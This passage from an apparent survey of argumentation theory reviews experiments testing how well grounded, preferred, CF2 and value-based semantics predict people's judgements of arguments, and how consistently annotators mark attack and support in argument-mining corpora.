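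The students worked in groups of three to five. Each student first drew arrows for the attacks alone, then discussed the drawing with the group, which tried to reach a consensus, and then drew the graph again alone. They went through the same three steps to mark each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The experimenters instructed them to set aside what they knew, and to accept an argument unless the other arguments gave a reason to reject it. To keep them from guessing, the experimenters also told them there was one correct answer, even for the sets on which the semantics disagree.

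After discussion, the drawings matched the intended graph for 89 per cent of possible arrows in the chain, 83 per cent in floating reinstatement and 88 per cent in the ring. These figures somewhat overstate how well the students did, because leaving out an arrow that does not belong also counts as a match. In the framework with the ring, thirteen of the twenty possible arrows should be absent, so a blank sheet would score 65 per cent. The share of intended attacks that students drew is a better measure, and it rose from 64 per cent before discussion to 80 per cent afterwards. Even after discussion, only 55 per cent of students drew the attack from the first laboratory's type of argument to the second's, although the experimenters had written the two conclusions to contradict each other.

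The verdicts on floating reinstatement were strong evidence against grounded semantics, which predicts "undecided" for both the defended argument and its attacker. The final answers to these two arguments matched preferred and CF2 semantics in 100 per cent of cases for arguments about scientific publications, 97.5 per cent for those about a calculating tool, and 67.5 per cent for those about news reports. In the news set, 27.5 per cent matched grounded semantics. The defended claim in that set was that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some students found it too implausible to accept, regardless of the other arguments.

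Preferred and CF2 semantics made different predictions for only two arguments in the experiment, the attacked one and the defended one beyond the ring (Olivia's and Peter's places). Twenty-five students judged both, giving fifty answers. Before discussion, 20 answers fitted CF2, 11 were "undecided", as preferred and grounded semantics predict, and 19 fitted neither. CF2 did not do reliably better than chance (p = .182). After discussion, 28 fitted CF2, 6 were "undecided" and 16 fitted neither, and Guillaume and colleagues found that CF2 did significantly better than chance (p < .001).

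These fifty answers came from only five groups. Members of each group had just tried to agree on an answer, so one persuasive argument could shift several answers at once, but the statistical test treats the answers as independent. Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have conformed to the majority. They included discussion because groups do better than individuals on difficult logic puzzles. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn what people conclude after careful thought. But the result is a weaker guide to how someone judges an argument alone, since the most common verdict on the defended argument before discussion was rejection.

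All 25 students also read the same text, in which the defended argument relied on an encyclopaedia from 1962 and the other sources dated from 2003 to 2008. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that some students dismissed the argument because its source was old, which would explain many of the answers that fitted neither prediction. If so, those students were responding to the age of the source, which abstract graphs don't represent.

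If people apply an acceptance rule to the attacks they see, the graphs they drew should predict their verdicts better than the intended graph does. The table shows the percentage of final verdicts that each semantics predicted. Random answers would give 33 per cent.

| Semantics | Applied to the intended graph | Applied to the participant's own drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 49.2 | 55.4 |
| Preferred | 68.0 | 63.4 |
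| CF2 | 72.4 | 63.6 |

For preferred and CF2 semantics, the students' own drawings predicted their verdicts less well. Guillaume and colleagues conclude that the students did not base their verdicts on their drawings. The drawings may instead be an imperfect record of what the students understood. One forgotten arrow can change the predicted verdict on several arguments, even if the student had that attack in mind when she judged them.

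### Twelve frameworks on the island

The island experiment avoided most of these difficulties. All its attacks were accusations of untrustworthiness, participants could not use prior knowledge about the claims, and they saw the graph beside the text. So they did not have to work out which attacks the experimenters intended, and the results depend much less on how well they read.

Sixty-one students took part, mostly in groups of three. They again answered alone, discussed in their groups, and then answered alone once more. Cramer and Guillaume wrote twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments, sixty arguments in all, and each student judged six of the frameworks. Cramer and Guillaume then compared the final answers with six semantics: grounded, preferred, CF2, semi-stable, stage and stage2. Semi-stable semantics chooses the complete extensions that leave as little undecided as possible,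 and stage semantics does the same with conflict-free sets. Stage2 applies stage semantics component by component, as CF2 does with maximal conflict-free sets. They measured fit as the percentage of answers that each semantics predicted.

| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 coherent students | 27 coherent students who departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
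| Grounded | 75.0 | 82.8 | 73.1 |
| Preferred | 68.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 |
| Stage2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Semi-stable | 62.8 | 68.1 | 65.8 |
| Stage | 62.8 | 67.1 | 67.0 |

Over all 61 students, CF2 and grounded semantics were about equally good predictors, and each was significantly better than the other four semantics. Grounded semantics had been by far the worst predictor in the previous experiment, so its success here needs explaining.

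Cramer and Guillaume looked for an explanation in differences between people. They first set aside 12 students whose answers often broke rules that all six semantics share, such as rejecting an argument if one has accepted its attacker. Of the other 49, whom they called coherent, 22 never gave a coherent answer that went against grounded semantics. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student could match it almost perfectly by ticking "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. In the example of Lisa and her neighbours, such a student would notice that everyone has an accuser and tick "undecided" five times. The other 27 seem to have worked through the alternatives, for example by seeing that Olivia loses whichever member of the ring one believes. CF2 predicted the answers of these 27 significantly better than any other semantics.

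The two groups partly reflect how the researchers sorted the students. The published percentages imply that grounded semantics predicted about 95 per cent of the answers in the group of 22, but a student who had coherently gone against it even once would not have been in that group. For the same reason, the lower score of grounded semantics in the group of 27 is not independent evidence against it. The comparison between CF2 and preferred semantics is more informative, because Cramer and Guillaume used neither to sort the students. CF2 already led preferred semantics by seven points before any sorting.

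It is also doubtful that the 22 were reasoning by grounded semantics, because a student who marks arguments undecided when the graph looks too complicated gives the same answers as one who computes the grounded extension. The training examples may have encouraged students to give up in this way. One example showed two islanders who accuse each other and explained that both arguments are undecided because there is no reason to prefer either. All six semantics give that answer, so the example did not favour any of them, but many of the later puzzles look like larger versions of it.

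Cramer and Guillaume think that more students chose "undecided" on the island because the frameworks were larger and the invented story made them harder to think about, but they note that nobody has tested this. The subject of the story could matter too. Even when readers know nothing about the claims in an invented story, they still know about liars, so they may distrust all the islanders who call each other liars, as in Horty's case. The two laboratories' disagreement about amylase, by contrast, does little to discredit either laboratory.

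### A ring of six

Among the 27 students, CF2 did worse than some of its rivals on only two arguments. Both belong to a framework containing a cycle of six accusations. Charlie accuses Dorothy, who accuses Emma, who accuses Fred, who accuses George, who accuses Hannah, who accuses Charlie. Emma and Fred also accuse Ivan, and Ivan accuses John.

Under preferred semantics, a visitor facing an even ring can believe either Charlie, Emma and George or Dorothy, Fred and Hannah. Each group includes someone who accuses Ivan, so Ivan's argument is rejected and John's is accepted. CF2 allows more choices because it requires only a maximal set without internal conflict. Dorothy and George form such a set, since each of the other four in the ring accuses or is accused by one of them. Neither accuses Ivan, so in this extension Ivan's argument is accepted and John's is rejected. Because its extensions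 give different verdicts, CF2 predicts "undecided" for both arguments, but the 27 participants' answers fitted better with rejecting Ivan's argument and accepting John's.

The choice of Dorothy and George is odd even without the experimental results. George discredits Hannah, who is Charlie's only accuser, yet the set leaves Charlie out. In *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, Cramer and van der Torre (2023) proposed SCF2, a variant that excludes such sets. It requires an extension to contain every argument that the extension does not attack, away from rings of odd length. They report that SCF2 explains the island judgements better than any earlier semantics. But Cramer and Guillaume had already called for roughly this kind of semantics based on those judgements, so a fair test of SCF2 needs new data.

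Students could give the same answers in both cases without considering extensions, simply by distrusting the person with the most accusers and then believing whoever that person accused. In the ring of three, that person is Olivia, who has three accusers while everyone else has one. In the ring of six, it is Ivan, who has two while everyone else has one. The island experiment included a framework that could distinguish this habit from the formal rules. In that framework, two members of a ring of five accuse a woman called Hannah. A student who counts accusers would reject her argument, while grounded, preferred and CF2 semantics all leave it undecided. Cramer and Guillaume published the answers to individual arguments only as shaded squares in a chart and did not discuss this possibility.

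### Whether belief follows the number of extensions

Three answer options also conceal differences between undecided arguments. Lisa's argument belongs to one of three CF2 extensions, and each argument about Nixon belongs to one of two, but the predicted answer is "undecided" in both cases. Cramer and Guillaume acknowledge that their comparison discards this information. Toniolo, Norman and Oren (2018), in *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, asked whether people make use of it. Their hypothesis was that a conclusion seems more believable when more of the preferred extensions contain it. They adapted a proposal by Thimm to give extensions probabilities and, treating all preferred extensions as equally probable, assigned each conclusion $r$ the ratio

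$$\mu(r) = \frac{\text{number of preferred extensions that contain } r}{\text{number of preferred extensions}}.$$

In one of their scenarios, a man called Joe belongs to a political party, has a job offer from a labour union, and was not at the union's office last week. The rules include that if Joe is a Republican, he does not believe in labour unions, and that in that case he could not have taken the job. Toniolo and colleagues show that the resulting framework has three preferred extensions. Joe is a Democrat in two of them and a Republican in one, so the ratio for "Joe is a Republican" is one third. Participants read the three extensions, described as possible worlds, and rated how likely they would be to believe the conclusion, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 5 ("extremely likely").

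Toniolo and colleagues recruited 420 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For comparison, they wrote a second version of each scenario without possible worlds, in which participants read a list of messages, learned what fraction of them contained the conclusion, and rated how likely a message was to contain it. In the 2017 workshop version of their paper, they reported a rank correlation of .288 between the ratings and the share of extensions, and .280 between the ratings and the share of messages. Both correlations were highly significant and did not differ reliably, which suggests that people treat a list of extensions much as they treat any other count of cases.

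In another set of scenarios, the conclusion itself stated a chance, for example that there is a 70 per cent chance that Joe is a Republican. The share of extensions alone no longer correlated reliably with the ratings (p = .228). The stated chance alone correlated weakly with them (.193), and the product of the two correlated more strongly (.293). People therefore seem to have considered both numbers to some extent, but mainly the stated chance.

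With a correlation of .288, the share of extensions containing a conclusion accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how people ranked the conclusions. The subject matter accounted for some of the rest, since scenarios with the same share sometimes received clearly different ratings. Toniolo and colleagues call the results preliminary. Participants were given the extensions as a list of numbered worlds, so the experiment shows how people use such a list, not whether they would draw one up when reading an argument. Each conclusion appeared in between one sixth and two thirds of the extensions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people regard a conclusion that appears in every extension, as Peter's argument does under CF2, as established or only as somewhat more likely than the others.

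## How prior knowledge, values and relevance change the verdict

Cramer and Guillaume invented their island so that participants could not draw on what they already knew about the claims. In ordinary arguments, people know something about the subject and often care about the outcome, but an attack graph represents neither. Other experiments used everyday topics, where these influences could affect the answers, and some measured them directly.

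### When one speaker is more credible

In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) tested a formal system by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor that allows arguments for preferring one source to another. For the test, they wrote short texts about a weather forecast, a political debate, buying a used car and a romantic relationship. In the political text, a politician argues on television that the citizens of Region X will be poorer if it becomes independent. A financial expert then presents a document showing that they will not. Since the expert is the more credible source, the system accepts the expert's argument and rejects the politician's.

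Each topic also had an extended version with one more argument. In the political text, the moderator mentions newer research by several economists that disputes the expert's document. In the weather and car texts, the new argument removes the reason for preferring the second speaker, which leaves the two speakers tied, like the two arguments about Nixon. In the romance text, it disputes the preference itself. The theory no longer justifies either speaker's conclusion in these texts, so Cerutti and colleagues predicted that most readers would say they could not tell who was right.

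They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 366 people who began, 199 failed a short English test. The 161 who finished each read one of the eight texts and chose between the first speaker, the second speaker and "cannot determine". The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

| Topic | Version | First speaker | Second speaker (preferred) | Cannot determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
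| Weather | base | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Weather | extended | 16 | 21 | 63 |
| Politics | base | 5 | 63 | 32 |
| Politics | extended | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Used car | base | 0 | 68 | 32 |
| Used car | extended | 24 | 24 | 52 |
| Romance | base | 13 | 69 | 19 |
| Romance | extended | 48 | 36 | 16 |

In the base versions, 48 of 77 readers (62 per cent) sided with the preferred speaker, largely as predicted. In the extended versions, 40 of 84 (48 per cent) chose "cannot determine". This was the most common answer but not a majority, although Cerutti and colleagues call it one. Without the romance text, it would have been a majority.

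The weather and car texts have the same formal structure, yet 45 per cent of readers were undecided about the weather in the base version, compared with 32 per cent about the car. When Cerutti and colleagues asked for reasons, most undecided readers of the car text said that they lacked information, while most undecided readers of the weather text gave reasons specific to the topic, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." A reader who gave this reason had in effect added an argument against both forecasters before the experimenters added theirs. The extended version changed answers about the weather less than answers about the car, and the change for the weather was not statistically significant (p = .187).

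About twenty people read each text, so 45 per cent was nine people and 32 per cent was seven. A test across all four base versions found no reliable effect of topic (p = .488). Participants' written reasons are better evidence for the influence of prior belief than the percentages are.

Topic had a significant effect on the extended versions, mainly because of the romance text, where almost half the readers sided with the first speaker. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that people judge romantic matters more subjectively and have more at stake in them. They also note that only this text included a direct challenge to the preference, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of topic from that of logical form.

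A theory can predict people's answers correctly even when they reason differently than it assumes. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the second speaker was more trustworthy than the first. In the base versions, the median was 6.5 for the car text and 2 for the romance text, but almost the same share of readers chose the second speaker in both. Readers of the romance text gave the answer the theory predicts, but they apparently rejected the preference it bases that prediction on.

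### Values that decide whether an attack succeeds

Cerutti's texts gave every reader the same reason to prefer a speaker. Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks instead let preferences vary with the audience. In these frameworks, an argument promotes a value, such as life or property, and an attack can fail if the audience cares more about the value the attacked argument promotes.

A value-based framework is a tuple $\langle Ar, att, V, val \rangle$, where $V$ is a set of values and $val$ assigns one of them to each argument. An audience is a ranking of the values, written $\succ$. For a given audience,

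$$b \text{ defeats } a \quad \text{if} \quad (b,a) \in att \ \text{ and not } \ val(a) \succ val(b).$$

One then removes the attacks that fail and applies Dung's rules to the framework that remains. If the audience ranks all values equally, every attack succeeds and the result is an ordinary argumentation framework.

One of Bench-Capon's examples concerns a diabetic, here called Martina, who has lost her insulin through no fault of her own. Before she falls into a coma, she runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and finds her out. There are four arguments:

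- A: Martina may go in and use Carla's insulin, because her life depends on it. (life)
- B: She may not, because that infringes on Carla's property. (property)
- C: She may, if she replaces the insulin after the emergency. (property)
- D: She may, and need not replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she is too poor to compensate Carla. (life)

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. If an audience ranks life above property, D defeats C. That leaves B without a defeater, so B is in. B's attack on A fails because A promotes the higher value, so A is in too. The other rankings work the same way.

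| Ranking | Attacks that succeed | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Life above property | D on C, C on B | A, B, D |
| Property above life | C on B, B on A | A, C, D |
| Equal | D on C, C on B, B on A | B, D |

An audience that ranks life first accepts both A and B, although one permits Martina to take the insulin and the other forbids it. Bench-Capon treats a failed attack as the end of the conflict. He calls D objectively acceptable because audiences accept it however they rank the values.

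*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments on this theory with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. In the first, 64 students read Martina's story and said which arguments won the debate. Of these, 59 per cent chose A, 25 per cent chose B and 67 per cent chose C. Only 1 per cent chose D, the argument that the theory accepts regardless of the audience's values.

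The experimenters suspected that readers were supplying their own objections, so they asked 62 new students to write down any important argument missing from the debate. Nineteen wrote something, and eleven of them objected to D or argued that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Carla might run out too, which would endanger her life. If a reader's objection defeats D, then C is in, B is out and A is in, however the two values are ranked. A and C together were the most common choice in the first experiment (31 per cent), and the readers who chose them may have been applying the theory correctly to a graph with an extra argument.

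It is hard to say which graph is right even without such additions. Bench-Capon drew the insulin case as a chain in one paper and as a ring in another, with A attacking C, C attacking B and B attacking A.

### Whether people's own rankings predicted their choices

To allow for differences between readers, the experimenters asked each student which value each argument promoted, which value mattered more, and which arguments defeated which. They used these answers to work out what the theory predicted for that student, then compared this with two simpler predictions. One applied Dung's rules to the defeats the student reported and ignored values. The other ignored the defeats and predicted that students accept whatever promotes the value they prefer. The third experiment, described below, used a criminal case instead of the insulin story. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

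| Experiment | Value-based framework | Defeats only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insulin, values compared directly | 69.6 | 66.4 | 71.9 |
| 2. Insulin, each value rated separately | 69.4 | 68.5 | 62.9 |
| 3. Illegally obtained evidence | 49.1 | 44.6 | 59.8 |

The results give mixed support to the experimenters' conclusion that acceptance follows the importance people give to values, regardless of how they see the attacks. In the first experiment, the confidence intervals of the three methods overlap. In the second, values alone did worse than the full theory, possibly because students rated the importance of each value from 1 to 10 instead of comparing the two values.

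None of the methods did well on the insulin story. A rule that ignored what individual students said and always predicted that A and C win and B and D lose would have been right about 75 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 73 per cent in the second. This rule has the advantage of being chosen after the results were known, but it shows that most of the other methods' apparent success could come from arguments on which nearly all the students agreed.

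The third experiment was simpler. Its 56 students read two arguments:

- A: The evidence shows that X committed the crime, so the court should convict him.
- B: However, the investigators broke the law to get that evidence, so the court cannot rely on it to convict him.

Most students (70 per cent) said that B attacks A, and only 18 per cent said that A attacks B. If the attack runs only from B to A, B is acceptable under the theory whatever the ranking, because nothing attacks it. Yet 45 per cent of the students chose A alone, 27 per cent chose B alone and 14 per cent chose both. Nine students matched the arguments to evidence and legality as intended and ranked evidence higher. According to the theory, B's attack fails for these students and they should accept both arguments, but eight of them accepted only A.

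When an attack failed, these students rejected the attacker as well, as if A had attacked B in return. A value-based framework with a mutual attack would give the same result, because only the attack by the argument with the higher value would succeed. This fits Cramer and Guillaume's finding that readers often interpret conflicts as mutual, but not what most of the students said about the direction of the attack. The experimenters suggest that some students may have misunderstood the question, which asked whether one argument "is used to attack" the other.

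Values alone also did best in the fourth experiment, in which 74 students judged two criminal cases with three arguments each. Values predicted 77 and 64 per cent of the choices in two groups, while the value-based framework predicted only about 35 per cent, even when any argument from the predicted set counted as a success. But these results are difficult to interpret because, in both experiments on criminal cases, students chose the winning argument before they ranked the values. A student who had just decided for conviction could easily have justified this by saying that evidence matters more than procedure. In the insulin experiments, where students gave their views on the values first, the values had little or no advantage as predictors.

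The fourth experiment suggests that verdicts may have influenced rankings. Its two cases had the same structure, but the arguments for conviction in one became arguments for acquittal in the other. Fifteen of the 74 students changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality between the cases, and the changes tended to favour arguments that helped the accused. However, the numbers are small, and the arguments students accepted did not differ significantly between the cases. If rankings do shift in this way, a framework that takes them as given explains less than it seems to.

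### Which argument people put forward next

The students in Argentina judged other people's arguments. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, studied what people say next, because they wanted to build software that suggests arguments during a discussion. They asked whether people choose justified arguments (those that belong to some extension) and concluded that argumentation theory predicts these choices poorly. They had already criticised the theory's fit with human argument in *Argumentation theory in the field* (2014).

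Their first experiment was a questionnaire for 64 American workers on Mechanical Turk and 78 Israeli computer science students. In one of its six scenarios, a couple is discussing whether to buy an SUV. One spouse says that it is the right choice, and the other replies that they cannot afford it. Participants took the part of the first spouse and chose what to say next:

- Good car loans are available from a bank.
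- The interest rates on car loans will be high.
- SUVs are very safe, and safety is important to us.
- There are high taxes on SUVs.

Participants chose the loan most often, at 37 per cent. In Rosenfeld and Kraus's graph, this is the only unjustified option, because the argument about interest rates attacks it and nothing attacks that argument. Across the six scenarios, participants chose a justified argument 67.3 per cent of the time, and only 8 per cent of them did so in every scenario.

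An average of 67.3 per cent may be no better than chance. Three of the four options were justified in both the SUV scenario and the one based on reporters discussing whether to publish a story about a minister, so someone choosing at random in either would pick a justified argument 75 per cent of the time.

The choice of the loan is also weaker evidence against Dung's theory than it appears, because it conflicts with the theory only if one counts a reply that the other spouse had not made. When participants choose what to say, nobody has mentioned interest rates, and only the loan answers the objection about cost. If the graph contains just the couple's arguments so far and the loan, then the loan is in, the objection is out and the case for the SUV is in, as in Ralph's case.

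Rosenfeld and Kraus also examined real discussions, starting with transcripts of 64 telephone conversations between Americans about capital punishment and trial by jury. They then had 144 Israeli students discuss in pairs whether to get a flu vaccination, using only statements from a list of forty. For each speaker, they checked whether some extension contained all the arguments the speaker used. Under preferred and grounded semantics, this was true of only about a third of speakers. When they left out arguments that nobody had used in the conversation, the figure rose to about half.

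This test is demanding because a speaker fails it by using even one unjustified argument. A shorter version of the study, *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (2015), counted individual arguments instead. In the telephone conversations, 41 to 43 per cent of the arguments used were justified, depending on the semantics. Of all the arguments in the graphs, 40 per cent were justified for capital punishment and 50 per cent for trial by jury, so speakers chose justified arguments about as often as they would have by chance. For the flu discussions, both versions give the same three percentages (44, 49 and 41), but the 2015 version describes them as shares of arguments and the 2016 version as shares of speakers' sets, so it is unclear what they measure.

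Dung's weakest condition, that accepted arguments must not attack each other, fit speakers' behaviour better, but 22 per cent of speakers still violated it by using at least two conflicting arguments. This is not necessarily irrational, since people may concede a point or change their minds during a discussion.

### Relevance and machine learning

An argument's closeness to the last one used did predict fairly well whether participants would choose it next. Rosenfeld and Kraus measured closeness as the number of arrows leading from a possible argument to the last one used. The arguments about the loan and the taxes are each one arrow from the objection about cost, and 72 per cent of participants chose one of them. Roughly a third chose the taxes, although that argument works against the spouse whose part they were playing.

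In the real discussions, a prediction made up of the three most relevant arguments included the right one about 57 per cent of the time. A machine learning model trained on other conversations about the same topic reached 71 to 76 per cent for capital punishment and did similarly well on the other topics. On the questionnaire, such a model predicted participants' sixth choice from their first five with 72 per cent accuracy for the Americans and 78 per cent for the Israelis. Always predicting the most popular answer was about 41 per cent accurate for the Americans.

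The comparison with argumentation theory is rather uneven, because the acceptance semantics used no data about what people usually say. When Rosenfeld and Kraus trained a model only on discussions of other topics, its three best guesses included the right argument 12 per cent of the time. The successful models had probably learnt more about which arguments are popular in debates on capital punishment or vaccination than about how people argue in general.

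The graph was still useful for prediction. Relevance is measured as a distance in the graph, and distance to the last argument was the most informative feature in the models for the questionnaire. A numerical strength computed from attacks and supports was the second most informative, but it mattered much less in the discussions.

Rosenfeld and Kraus then tested nine programs that suggested arguments to one person in each of 153 further conversations about the flu vaccine. On average, participants used 62 per cent of the suggestions from a program that combined machine learning with relevance, and 47 per cent from one that used relevance alone. They used 11 per cent of the suggestions from a program that chose arguments from the grounded extension, and 10 per cent of random suggestions.

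### Graphs that the speakers never saw

All these scores depend on graphs that the participants did not draw or approve. Rosenfeld and Kraus adapted the questionnaire scenarios from published examples and compiled the flu arguments from debate sites and medical columns. For the telephone conversations, a hired annotator identified the arguments and decided which ones attacked or supported each other, consulting a second expert only when unsure. A speaker who saw different attacks could have followed an acceptance rule and still been counted as breaking it. The flu list includes the statement that the speaker may be allergic to the vaccine, which is a strong argument only for someone with private reason to believe it.

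The choice of semantics adds further uncertainty. Rosenfeld and Kraus used bipolar frameworks with a 2008 adaptation of Dung's semantics. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex later distinguished deductive, necessary and evidential support, which carry attacks from one argument to another in different ways. Scoring the same conversations under one of these readings could change which arguments count as justified. The poor results are therefore evidence against one combination of graph, reading of support and acceptance rule, and it is not clear which part is at fault.

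### Accepting, believing and using an argument

People also had different tasks in the three studies. Cerutti and colleagues asked whose position was correct, which concerns belief in a conclusion. The students in Argentina mainly said which arguments won, which is closer to the acceptance that Dung's theory describes. Rosenfeld and Kraus recorded which arguments people chose to use.

The first insulin experiment measured both acceptance and belief by asking students which arguments won and how far they agreed with the conclusions. Students who accepted an argument agreed with its conclusion in 98 per cent of cases. Students who agreed with a conclusion accepted the argument for it in only 86 per cent of cases, because a student could think that Martina must replace the insulin for reasons that argument C does not mention.

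People may use an argument they do not accept, or leave out one they do. The spouse who wants the SUV may mention the loan while privately expecting the interest rates to be too high, hoping the other will not think of that. The same spouse may accept the argument that SUVs are safe but leave it out because the conversation is about money. Treating either choice as evidence about acceptance assumes that people say what they find acceptable and leave out what they do not. Rosenfeld and Kraus did not test that assumption.

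## How consistently trained readers mark attack and support in real text

Rosenfeld and Kraus relied mainly on one hired annotator to decide which remarks in the telephone conversations they studied attacked or supported each other. A second annotator might have drawn a different graph. Researchers in argument mining, who build software that finds arguments in text, have measured how often annotators disagree. They need texts with the arguments already marked to train and test their programs, so they ask several people to mark the same texts independently and compare the results.

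### From a passage to a graph

Annotators usually work in four steps. They cut the text into units, typically clauses or sentences, and decide which units contribute to an argument. They then link each of these to the unit it bears on, and label the link as attack or support. Peldszus and Stede (2013), in *Ranking the annotators*, tested a version of this task on short German texts that they had written themselves. One of them runs roughly as follows:

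1. Energy-saving bulbs contain a lot of toxic material.
2. An ordinary one may hold up to five milligrams of mercury, for example.
3. Shops should therefore stop selling them,
4. unless the bulbs are practically unbreakable.
5. Unfortunately, they are not.

Unit 3 is the central claim. Unit 1 supports it, unit 2 supports unit 1 with an example, and unit 5 attacks unit 4. Unit 4's target is harder to identify. *Towards segment-based recognition of argumentation structure in short texts* (Peldszus, 2014) gives a graph of this passage in which unit 4 attacks the link between units 1 and 3. This is called an undercut, because the writer accepts that the bulbs contain toxins but denies that this is a reason to ban them. This reading depends on the unstated premise that the toxins do no harm inside an intact bulb. Another careful reader might take unit 4 as an exception to the proposed ban and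 mark it as a rebuttal, which is an attack on unit 3 itself.

As long as unit 5 defeats unit 4, the ban is acceptable on both readings. Without unit 5, the choice of reading matters. Suppose somebody adds that the bulbs also give poor light. If unit 4 is an undercut, it does not affect this new reason for a ban, but if it is a rebuttal, it still attacks the ban.

The 26 students who annotated these texts often disagreed about whether an objection was a rebuttal or an undercut. When one student marked an objection as an undercut, another marked it as a rebuttal 47 per cent of the time and as an undercut only 15 per cent.

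### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two readers give the same answer, but this can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers look at 100 pairs of units and say whether the first unit in each pair attacks the second. Each reader marks ten attacks, and six of these are the same. They also agree that 86 pairs contain no attack, so their agreement is 92 per cent.

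Most of this agreement would have occurred anyway. If both readers had marked ten pairs at random, they would both say "attack" for 1 per cent of pairs (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "no attack" for 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $A_o$ with this expected agreement $A_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56.$$

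A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two readers had marked none of the same pairs as attacks, they would still have agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs, but kappa would have been slightly negative.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two readers. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreements. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. Krippendorff regarded values of at least 0.8 as reliable and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions.

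### Essays, constructed texts and televised debates

For *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) collected 402 essays from a website where students post their writing for feedback. Three annotators independently marked 80 of them. One had taken part in an earlier study, and the other two learned the task by reading 31 pages of guidelines. The annotators first read the whole essay to find its topic and the writer's position, because this had improved agreement in the earlier study. Before the annotators drew links, the researchers merged their choices of units into one set so that everyone linked the same units.

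Annotators of the short texts in the German corpus skip the first two steps, because the researchers supplied the units and every unit was part of the argument. Three experts annotated the same 23 texts as the students and reached a kappa of 0.95 on whether a unit supports or attacks something. This is nearly perfect agreement, but two of the experts had written the guidelines, and the researchers wrote the texts to illustrate the structures that the guidelines describe. In *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts*, Peldszus and Stede (2016) later added about 90 texts by other writers. One expert annotated the full corpus and colleagues checked the result, so the published kappas don't cover the added texts.

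Televised debate is much less orderly. *QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) annotates thirty episodes of the BBC programme *Question Time*, in which members of the public question a panel of politicians and other guests. More than sixty students took a 15-hour course, and the researchers chose the best 38 as annotators. To measure agreement, they had a second person annotate four excerpts from each episode. The result was 0.56 on CASS, a score that combines agreement on units, on links and on what speakers were doing with their words (asserting, asking, disagreeing and so on). US2016, a similar corpus of American presidential election debates, scored 0.75.

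| Texts | Annotators | Preparation | Agreement on units | Agreement on relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 3 | 31 pages of guidelines | 0.77 | 0.71 (support), 0.74 (attack) |
| Constructed texts, experts | 3 | two had written the guidelines | units supplied | 0.95 (support or attack), 0.83 (whole graph) |
| Constructed texts, students | 26 | about 35 minutes | units supplied | 0.58 (support or attack), 0.38 (whole graph) |
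| US2016 debates | 4 | 50 hours | 0.75 (combined) | 0.75 (combined) |
| QT30 debates | 38 | 15 hours | 0.56 (combined) | 0.56 (combined) |

The debate scores are on a different scale from the others, so they cannot show that debates are harder to annotate than essays. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues attribute the gap between the two debate corpora to their larger and more varied team. The difference in training could also explain some of it.

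In studies that report separate scores, annotators usually agree more about units than about relations. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), a study of 226 Chinese essays, reports a kappa of 0.95 for the boundaries of units and 0.68 for relations. *A School Student Essay Corpus* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.81 for units and 0.58 for relations, though some of the disagreement about relations came from disagreement about units. Raw agreement can overstate consistency because annotators sometimes agree by chance. In *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020), annotators of student peer reviews gave the same answer about support for 94 per cent of pairs, but alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.49.

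Compared with these corpora, the graphs in the experiments are unusual because nearly all their links are attacks. In the essays, annotators marked 18.4 per cent of possible pairs as support and 0.9 per cent as attack, or about twenty supports for every attack. In QT30, attacks make up about 9 per cent of relations, and almost two thirds of these are between statements by the same speaker. One guest, for example, reported official guidance that asylum seekers could safely return to Kabul, and then called it absurd. Attacks are common in the German short texts (37 per cent of relations), but the researchers had asked the writers to include at least one objection.

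### Missing links and opposite labels

Two annotators can disagree because only one sees a link, or because both see it but give it opposite labels. Stab and Gurevych calculated how often each happened in the essays. Each row of the table shows a label that one annotator chose, and the columns show the percentage of the time another annotator chose each label for the same pair.

| One annotator's label | Other: support | Other: attack | Other: no link |
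|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 60.5 | 0.6 | 38.9 |
| Attack | 10.7 | 58.7 | 30.7 |
| No link | 8.6 | 0.4 | 91.0 |

Most disagreement is about whether a link exists. When both annotators linked a pair, the second agreed with the first 99 per cent of the time if the first had called it support, and 85 per cent of the time if the first had called it an attack. Stab and Gurevych found that annotators often agreed that a unit was a premise but disagreed about what it was a premise for, especially in paragraphs with several claims or long chains of reasons. They also found that annotators tended to overlook concessions. In a sentence like "although technology complicates some people's lives, its convenience matters more", the first half attacks the second, but annotators often didn't split the sentence.

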